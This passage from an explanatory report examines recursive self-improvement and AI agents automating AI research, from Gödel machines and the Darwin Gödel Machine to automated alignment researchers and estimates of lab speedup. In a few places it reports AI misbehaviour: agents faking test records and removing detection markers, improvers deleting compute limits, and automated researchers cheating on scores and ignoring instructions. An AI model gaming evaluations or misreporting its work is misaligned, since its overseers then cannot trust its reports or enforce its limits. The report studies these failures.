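When it finds both, it switches. The value of keeping p includes the chance of finding something better later. Suppose the machine's expected reward is 100 if it never changes, 110 if it switches to a certain new program, and 150 if it keeps searching. The machine won't switch, even though the new program is an improvement, because searching has a higher expected reward. Schmidhuber therefore calls any change the machine makes globally optimal, given its axioms and its limited time and memory.

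Useful proofs of this kind can rarely be found. For instance, a tool for running tests might help a coding agent or confuse it. The effect depends on how a language model with billions of weights responds to the tool, and nobody has axioms that describe that. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement, but adds that people can't do much in such cases either. That seems wrong, since programmers constantly improve software by trying things out.

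A machine also has trouble proving that its successor will reason correctly. Suppose a machine acts only on what it can prove, and its proposed successor would work the same way from the same axioms. The machine can't list all the successor's future proofs, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. Because they share axioms, the machine would have to prove that its own proofs are always right.

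Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. It says that a consistent system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove the sentence "if this system proves P, then P is true" only if it can also prove P. For example, let P be "1 = 2". A system that proved "if this system proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2" could also prove that 1 doesn't equal 2, so it could conclude that it never proves 1 = 2. It would then have proved its own consistency, and Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can do that.

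The machine could still trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013. It applies mainly to changes in how the machine reasons, which recursive self-improvement would need most. For other changes, a machine could prove, for instance, that a faster sorting routine gives the same results as the old one, without relying on anything its successor might prove later.

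### Improving the improver

Later systems test changes instead of proving that they work. An early example is the *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023), which starts with an "improver", a short program that asks a language model for better versions of another program and returns the one with the highest score. If s is the program to improve, u is its scoring function and L is the language model, the improver I produces a new program, I(u, s, L). The improver's own score, û, is the average score of the programs it produces on a set of tasks. Because the improver is also a program with a score, it can work on its own code:

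Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

The main test was a puzzle with strings of ten bits. Each string's label depends on whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of 1s, but some labels are wrong. The program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use search methods such as genetic algorithms, which combine parts of good solutions. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the scores fell.

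Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers, after four rounds, on five new tasks. It beat the original improver on all five. The score rose from 21 to 75 per cent on a standard logic problem called 3-SAT, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. They warn that an improver that does better on such tasks isn't necessarily better at improving itself. Because the language model never changed, they don't call this full recursive self-improvement.

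### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to coding agents. It edits an agent's scaffold, the code that surrounds the language model and gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only that one. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent reads the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. A mediocre agent can therefore stay in the archive and lead to a good one many rounds later.

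After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in Python projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had gained better editing tools, ways to manage long inputs, and a procedure for reviewing their own solutions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never worked on their successors. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest agent. The full system did better than both. The first comparison resembles one Lenat could have run with Eurisko, and it suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements. However, one SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, so repeating the comparison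 enough times to measure the difference well would be expensive.

The system also gamed its own evaluation. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that took part in the project, reported that some agents claimed to have run tests when they hadn't, and faked records showing that the tests had passed. The researchers then scored agents on how well they avoided such false claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect them, much as Eurisko's H59 had inflated its own rating.

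The method assumes that an agent good at fixing other people's code is also good at improving its own. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, relies less on this assumption. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides the search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants.

The language model's weights stayed fixed throughout the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs, as did the code that managed the archive and chose which agent to modify. Two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure for making changes, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

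### Four rounds of automated training

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that does change a model's weights. Its agents carried out the later stages of training for a 30-billion-weight NVIDIA Nemotron model that was competing in a public contest on logic puzzles. People first wrote a working training program, then left the agents to run the experiments.

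In each of four rounds, eight agents started with copies of the original program. One ran it unchanged, to show how much results varied by chance, and the other seven tried different kinds of changes, such as a new mix of training data. Another agent read a summary of the results and wrote instructions for the next round. The system had an internal test and submitted models to the contest's public leaderboard.

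| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents raised the internal score on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. The next set of instructions therefore called for changes that might help on the leaderboard even if they lowered the internal score. Shi and colleagues regard this as a genuine discovery about how to do the research. The decision was sensible, but people had already instructed the system, in its rules, to trust the leaderboard over the internal test and to watch for gaps between the two.

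The final score was one point below the best human entry and placed eighth out of about 4,000 on 1 June 2026. That is impressive for a process without human intervention, but the system checked the leaderboard after every round, so it may have adapted partly to that particular set of puzzles. Shi and colleagues ran only one campaign, and by the second round chance variation was already obscuring small gains on the internal test.

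Every round also started from the original Nemotron model. In an earlier design, agents built on one another's unfinished work, but accidental differences accumulated until it was impossible to tell which changes had helped. In the final design, the agents had better instructions by the fourth round, but the improved model never took over any of the research. The system therefore automated AI research, but its output did not make the agents doing that research more capable.

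### Writing weights without training

In the MIT study by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra repaired a small model without training it. The model, a version of Qwen with about 0.8 billion weights, often repeated itself until it reached the limit on the length of its answers. Astra traced the problem to one pattern in the network's internal signals and changed 131,072 weights to weaken that pattern. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports that the share of answers that reached the limit fell from 93 to 33 per cent, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

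Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the score from 6.7 to 58.1 per cent with a different edit. About a third of that gain came from making Qwen's choice of words more random, which users can usually do by changing a setting. The same approach didn't help Gemma, a small model that rarely gets stuck. The edits therefore seem to have helped Qwen finish answers it could already give, rather than making it better at mathematics.

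Astra had also written whole networks from scratch, including one that plays the video game Breakout. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute reproduced this result in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). They asked two models to translate one of their own Breakout networks into Python, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Astra's original Breakout network, in which only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero, was in effect an ordinary program. A few units predict where the ball will land, and others move the paddle there.

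Writing a network's weights directly works much less well when nobody knows how to write the program. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right about 50 per cent of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82 per cent, and training a network of the same size gave 97 per cent. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) found that models' hand-written networks came close to their own Python programs but didn't surpass them. Since people train networks largely to do what they can't program, writing the weights directly loses much of the benefit of using a network.

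It can still add specific skills. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), a coding agent gave small models new components. One of them adds numbers of up to 30 digits without error, although the agent could test it only on numbers of up to 12 digits. But the components didn't improve the models' general abilities.

In all these experiments, one model edited another. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with 27 billion weights edited itself. The model could inspect its weights, run code on them and test its edits on practice problems, but the researchers blocked gradient descent and other standard training methods. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. One of the faults it fixed was again repetition. The unedited model had repeated the same sentence 549 times on one problem.

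In five of the eight sessions Fan and colleagues ran, the model withdrew its edit. Two of the other three produced statistically clear gains. They write that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, but every session started from the original weights, so no edit helped the model make the next one. Smaller models in the same family did worse. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

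### Why do the gains level off?

A fixed language model limits what a better scaffold can achieve. On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had reported in October 2024 that this version scored 49 per cent with a simple scaffold written by its engineers. That score isn't exactly comparable with the Darwin Gödel Machine's, because Zhang and colleagues tested agents on only part of the benchmark. But the scores suggest that 80 rounds of self-editing mostly recovered what the model could already do with good tools. More rounds might have raised the score further, since nobody knows the highest score that model can reach.

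A narrow score can also rise without real improvement, as it did in the third round of A-Evolve-Training. In early trials of STOP, the researchers wrote limits on computing into the improver's prompt, and later versions of the improver deleted them. Even a real gain on one task may make a system worse at others. In SEAL, a 2025 system from MIT, a language model writes its own training examples and then learns from them. El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that SEAL got considerably worse at earlier tasks after repeated updates. A score that covered only the newest task would not have shown this decline.

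The easiest gains also run out. Once an edit has stopped a model from repeating itself, making the same edit again won't help. A-Evolve-Training gained four points on the leaderboard in its first two rounds and two points in the next two, though four rounds are too few to establish a trend. How soon the easy gains run out depends on the task. In *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026), two Qwen models went through ten rounds of self-improvement. They improved substantially on simulated household tasks, and on simulated science experiments most of the gains came in the later rounds. But their scores on a set of search questions hardly changed.

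Developers can raise these limits by training a better base model, writing broader tests or choosing harder tasks, but this takes much more than editing code. A new model needs chips and a long training run, and developers have to test how well it works outside the benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite the code that trains its language model, but Zhang and colleagues left this for future work because training takes so much computing power. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a five-level scale of self-improvement that researchers in China proposed in September 2026. At the lower levels, people still lead most of the development.

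Including training in the loop would also make each round much slower. The Darwin Gödel Machine completed 80 rounds in about two weeks. If each round required a new base model that took three months to build, 80 rounds would take 20 years.

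## How much AI research can AI agents do?

Building a new base model takes months of work, and developers now give much of this work to AI agents. The work includes engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas, choosing which problems to work on, and judging the results. Agents are already very good at engineering and at running experiments towards a clear goal. There is less evidence about how well they propose ideas, choose problems and judge results, and that evidence is harder to interpret.

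### Engineering

In 2024 Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR built RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems, to compare agents with human experts. In one problem, the agent or expert has to write a faster kernel. In another, they have to use small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run. Each problem comes with a working but mediocre solution. An automatic evaluator scores each attempt on a scale where that solution gets 0 and METR's own strong solution gets 1.

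Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The agents tried things much faster than the experts, and with two hours per problem the best agents scored four times as high. But the experts gained more from additional time. With eight hours they scored slightly higher than the agents, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high.

Those agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which are long out of date. Anthropic runs a similar test on each new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours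 to make the code four times faster.

A researcher with a month to work on the task would presumably get well past the human figure of fourfold. The original code must also have been very inefficient for a 52-fold gain to be possible. By contrast, AlphaEvolve found only a 23 per cent gain in a kernel that Google's engineers had already optimised. Anthropic's test therefore shows that Claude has become much better at speeding up code, but not that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster.

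Agents also do well at the messier engineering that a laboratory needs every day. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers, some text about the problem, and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

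Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of its staff's most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session succeeded, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

### Experiments with a fixed goal

In April 2026, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model using a weaker one that makes mistakes. A method scores 0 per cent if the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 100 per cent if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized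 models.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents, which they call automated alignment researchers, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Five worked on each problem at once. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, write up a method, and use it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the other agents could see the result and build on it. This continued for up to 48 hours.

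For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. With two benchmarks, closing 64 per cent of one gap and 16 per cent of the other gives

√(0.64 × 0.16) = 0.32.

If the method achieves nothing on one benchmark, the mean is zero however well it does on the other, so the agents couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easier one.

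The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems. The methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large as those in their experiments.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 human researchers. The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for its experiments, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

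Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't an equal contest. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, so they couldn't correct mistakes. On three of the seven problems, no human idea raised the score while leaving the model's other abilities intact, though a second attempt might have fixed this. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem, while people submitted about four. The best of 150 measurements is also likely to be partly due to luck.

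In a further test, 30 groups of agents started from one of the human ideas and 30 chose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well, which suggests that agents don't need an expert to choose a direction for them on problems like these. But all the groups had read the same human research and relied on it heavily. For the problem of agreeing with users, 98 per cent of the agents' methods used one basic technique, which built on a paper from 2023.

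Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets, and the best raised the early version's score on an automated safety audit to 65 per cent. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full safety training. Recursive self-improvement would require weaker models to do useful work on stronger ones, as Sonnet 5 did here. But Sonnet 5 only improved the stronger model's behaviour on a known list of problems and did not make it more capable.

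### Two questions without a score

Much AI research has no benchmark that shows when a question has been answered. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on the main questions of two papers that other researchers had written but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Those researchers could judge the results in detail because they had spent months on the same questions.

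One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running Claude, and a separate budget for chips. It had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences.

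The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty connections to rented chips, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, gave the agents an extra day and asked them to make their papers easier to read. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

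The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand, and gave up as soon as the results were disappointing. The agent studying tables rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no method of the kind it was looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap".

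Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts and noticed many of the problems that the human authors later described. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, but they needed to design a better experiment or start again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also ignored explicit instructions, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

To check whether Claude or the scaffold had caused the failure, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent found a real-world dataset, which the first agent had mostly not used. But it spent nearly all its budget on early ideas, ran out of money after about two days, and also failed to make an original contribution.

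Two questions are a very small sample. The original authors knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. They had also spent much longer than six days on the work. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the study's designers were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. But the papers' faults were serious enough that these biases probably didn't change the verdict. A bigger reason for caution is that both models are now out of date, and newer ones might do better.

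### Choosing problems and judging results

Anthropic has tested whether Claude can make some of the small decisions in a research project. Its staff picked 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed Claude each session only up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

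Claude Opus 4.5's choice of next step beat the researcher's in 51 per cent of 129 cases in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's did so in 64 per cent in April 2026. Chance alone could move either figure by about eight points in either direction. Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher made a poor decision, so Claude would almost certainly do worse against researchers' ordinary decisions. The improvement is more informative than either score, though the test covers only the next step in a project that someone else had chosen.

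People still choose nearly all the projects. OpenAI says that its staff set research priorities and decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up a model. It also found that high-level planning accounted for a tiny fraction of its agents' output. This is weak evidence that agents leave these decisions to people, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines.

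Results are also hard to judge because an agent can produce research that looks convincing but is wrong, and neither people nor other agents may notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this danger would remain in safety research even if the agents were trying to help, because many of the tasks have no clear test of success. A laboratory could then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't.

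When agents are given a clear score to improve, they sometimes try to manipulate it. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts they monitored. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. A few agents disguised methods that broke the rules. None of the cheating affected the methods that Chen and colleagues reported, but they warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

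### What the laboratories claim

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". A year earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set that month as the deadline, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

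The definition doesn't require the system to succeed at any particular rate or to work without help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so a researcher usually can't assign a day's work and come back when it is finished. The word "intern" still fits, since human interns need supervision too. OpenAI aims to have a more capable "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

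Anthropic reports that the share of its code written by Claude rose from a few per cent before February 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. An engineer still directs and reviews the work. Many of the company's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and has since become about as good, though some disagree. But the share counts a line of routine code the same as a line that tests a new idea, so it is a poor measure of how much of the research Claude does.

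Outsiders have little information with which to check such claims. METR (2026) reviewed the statements about automated research in a February risk report from Anthropic and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how difficult it is to get accurate answers to such questions. CSET notes that the public evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

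*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes, among other measures, tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than people. If agents took over researchers' jobs, this share should rise. It could also rise because a laboratory bought more chips for training, so it would need to be read alongside other measures.

### OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

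In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, so OpenAI must put adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could create entirely new ways of causing such harm.

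In the 2025 framework, a model is High for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they had in 2024. The category's name is easy to misunderstand, because such a model helps people build AI systems but doesn't have to improve itself. Full automation of AI research belongs to the Critical level.

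OpenAI gave Astra five tests, which the blog thezvi quotes from the model's safety report. Astra had to speed up a chip program, speed up the training of a small language model, and find out why some of OpenAI's own research experiments had failed. It also had to improve a trained model at a given task within a fixed budget, and build a model that made accurate predictions from competition data. These tests suit a threshold about engineering help, but none requires Astra to decide what is worth studying.

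OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released alongside Astra, fell short of the High level. The difference between the two models may be small. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on a programming benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thinks the five tests don't give a very good picture by themselves but are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience using the model.

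### Can many attempts replace research taste?

Researchers often say agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic says people still have the advantage here. The two rejected papers support that view, because the agents had good initial ideas, working code and money left over, but didn't know what to do when their first experiments failed.

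The opposing view is that most AI progress doesn't require much taste. Anthropic argues that major new ideas, such as the transformer, arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Agents can try many more fixes than people. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected agents to progress from coding to doing AI research more independently. One researcher from a leading laboratory said a model that is really good at coding is almost already very good at AI research. The academics interviewed were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion than the laboratory researchers.

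The more each experiment costs, the less an agent can make up for weaker judgement by trying more ideas. Suppose one in five of an experienced researcher's ideas works, but only one in 50 of an agent's. On average, the researcher needs five experiments to find a good idea and the agent needs 50. If an experiment costs $2, the researcher spends $10 per good idea and the agent spends $100, a difference that hardly matters. If an experiment costs $100,000, the researcher spends $500,000 and the agent spends $5 million, so the researcher's judgement saves $4.5 million per good idea.

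Making many attempts also helps only if someone can recognise the good ones. Chen and colleagues used benchmarks for this, and Karpathy's autoresearch agent used five-minute training runs. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues used AI reviewers in their own review process, and these rejected every draft. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers were good judges or would have rejected any paper, because neither agent produced a good paper to test them on.

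Small experiments can also be misleading, as they often were in the search that led to Lion. Chen and colleagues expect a similar difficulty in safety research. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and a laboratory can't test hundreds of fixes for such failures in one weekend.

So far, many cheap attempts seem able to replace much of the need for taste when experiments are small and the score is reliable. There is no comparable evidence for research that needs expensive experiments or has no agreed measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work on frontier models is research of this kind. The two rejected papers are weak evidence of how far automation can go if most of the work consists of improving scores on known measures, but the agents' success with benchmarks matters less if progress depends on a few unusual ideas.

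Taste may also improve with training, as other abilities have. Anthropic points out that models once couldn't explain why a joke was funny and later learned to. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on research results to predict whether an idea will work before anyone tests it. Agents that run thousands of experiments would produce many such results. The model would learn most about cheap experiments, because those would supply most of the examples. It would have far fewer examples of large training runs, where good judgement saves the most money.

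## Is AI already speeding up AI development?

Agents can speed up AI progress even if they are poor judges of expensive experiments, because they take over so much of the other work. Evidence of this speedup ranges from counts of code, which are easy to collect but hard to interpret, to how quickly new models improve.

### How much is eight times as much code worth?

Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This increase is more informative than Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges, which was more than 80 per cent by May 2026. That share would be just as high if Claude had only replaced human typing line for line.

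Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what this implies for uplift. He takes the increase as eightfold per contributor per day, compared with 2021 to 2024, and says that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. He starts with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs two inputs:

Y = Cᵝ × O¹⁻ᵝ.

Here Y is a researcher's output, C is the amount of code, O is the amount of other work, such as thinking and planning experiments, and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If code increases by a factor M and the other work stays the same, the uplift is Mᵝ. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, which gives

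8⁰·⁵ ≈ 2.83.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed share of researchers' time spent coding. If that share were a third, the same formula would give an uplift of 2, and if it were a quarter, about 1.7. Kwa says he is quite unsure of the share, but he uses a half throughout.

He does test another assumption, about how well code can substitute for other work. A more general formula represents this with a number σ. When σ is low, more code is of little use without more of everything else, just as left shoes are of little use without right ones. When σ is high, one can largely replace the other, like butter and margarine. For each value of σ, Kwa calculated how much faster coding must have become for researchers to produce eight times as much code.

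| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

In the first row, researchers code 23 times faster and use the hours they save for other work. In the last row, they code only about four times faster but do hardly anything else. The uplift is similar in each case, partly by coincidence, because the effect of σ almost cancels out when the amount of code increases by a factor close to e² (about 7.4).

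All these figures are based on the assumption that a line of code is equally valuable before and after AI. When Kwa instead assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, the uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate drops to between 1.84 and 2.08.

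Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output per person rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level over the next two quarters, but the newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones.

But some of the extra code may do little for research. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical analysis just to check one result, which nobody would have done by hand. A commenter on Kwa's argument says their product development team can now test more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa thinks these effects would have to be very large to bring the uplift below 2, and his central estimate is about 2.5. But if coding took up a smaller share of work time, that alone would bring the uplift below 2, so a figure slightly below 2 is also easy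 to defend. On the other hand, he assumes that AI doesn't help with other work. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, his original estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

A laboratory speeds up less than its researchers do, because research also needs chips. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

speed of research = (speed of labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (compute)⁰·⁴⁵.

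With the same amount of compute, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5.

### What do researchers say about their own work?

People can account for the value of their code when they estimate how much AI helps them. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. It asked how much more valuable their work was with AI and how much faster they did it. The two can differ a great deal. Someone who uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week saves a lot of time, but she may not have needed the chart enough to make it without AI.

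The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR used three questions to measure the gain in value. One asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, an employer would need to hire to replace them. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value. On one question, the typical respondent put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

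The answers are probably too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's employees gave lower figures than any other group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate the benefit. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see the resulting work for two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

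Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In the spring of 2026, they typically estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would literally mean that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having each technical employee do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. The post calls a gain of this size very unlikely.

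Anthropic's own statements also conflict with a fourfold gain in labour. By Greenblatt's formula, such a gain would make research about 2.1 times as fast, but in April the company said its acceleration was still "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. It also said that most of the benefit was in engineering rather than research judgement.

By October the figure had risen to 12, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). By the same formula, a 12-fold gain in labour would make research almost four times as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees' estimates had doubled within a few months, after they switched from Claude Mythos 5 to a more capable internal model. The rise probably reflects a real improvement, but the number isn't a useful measure of it. Employees gave their answers in informal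 Slack polls, and METR considered the answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them.

### Why controlled trials stopped working

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced open-source developers without relying on their impressions. It randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. AI made them about 20 per cent slower, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

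The models in that trial are long out of date, and Kwa thinks the result was partly due to the developers' inexperience with AI, so the trial is poor evidence about laboratories in late 2026. It is still a useful warning about surveys, because the developers misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points and didn't notice that they were working more slowly.

METR ran another trial in late 2025. Kwa says that by then AI had become so useful that developers were reluctant to work without it, which prevented a reliable measurement. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. If she won't risk having to do the first five without AI, she will offer only the others for the trial. The trial will find that AI doesn't help, even though it reduces her total working time by a quarter.

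Trials also become more expensive as AI improves, because researchers have to pay people to do tasks without AI that would take much less time with it. Even a perfect trial would measure how much AI helps individuals rather than a whole laboratory.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence about a whole laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined internal data that outsiders had never seen, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees.

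METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

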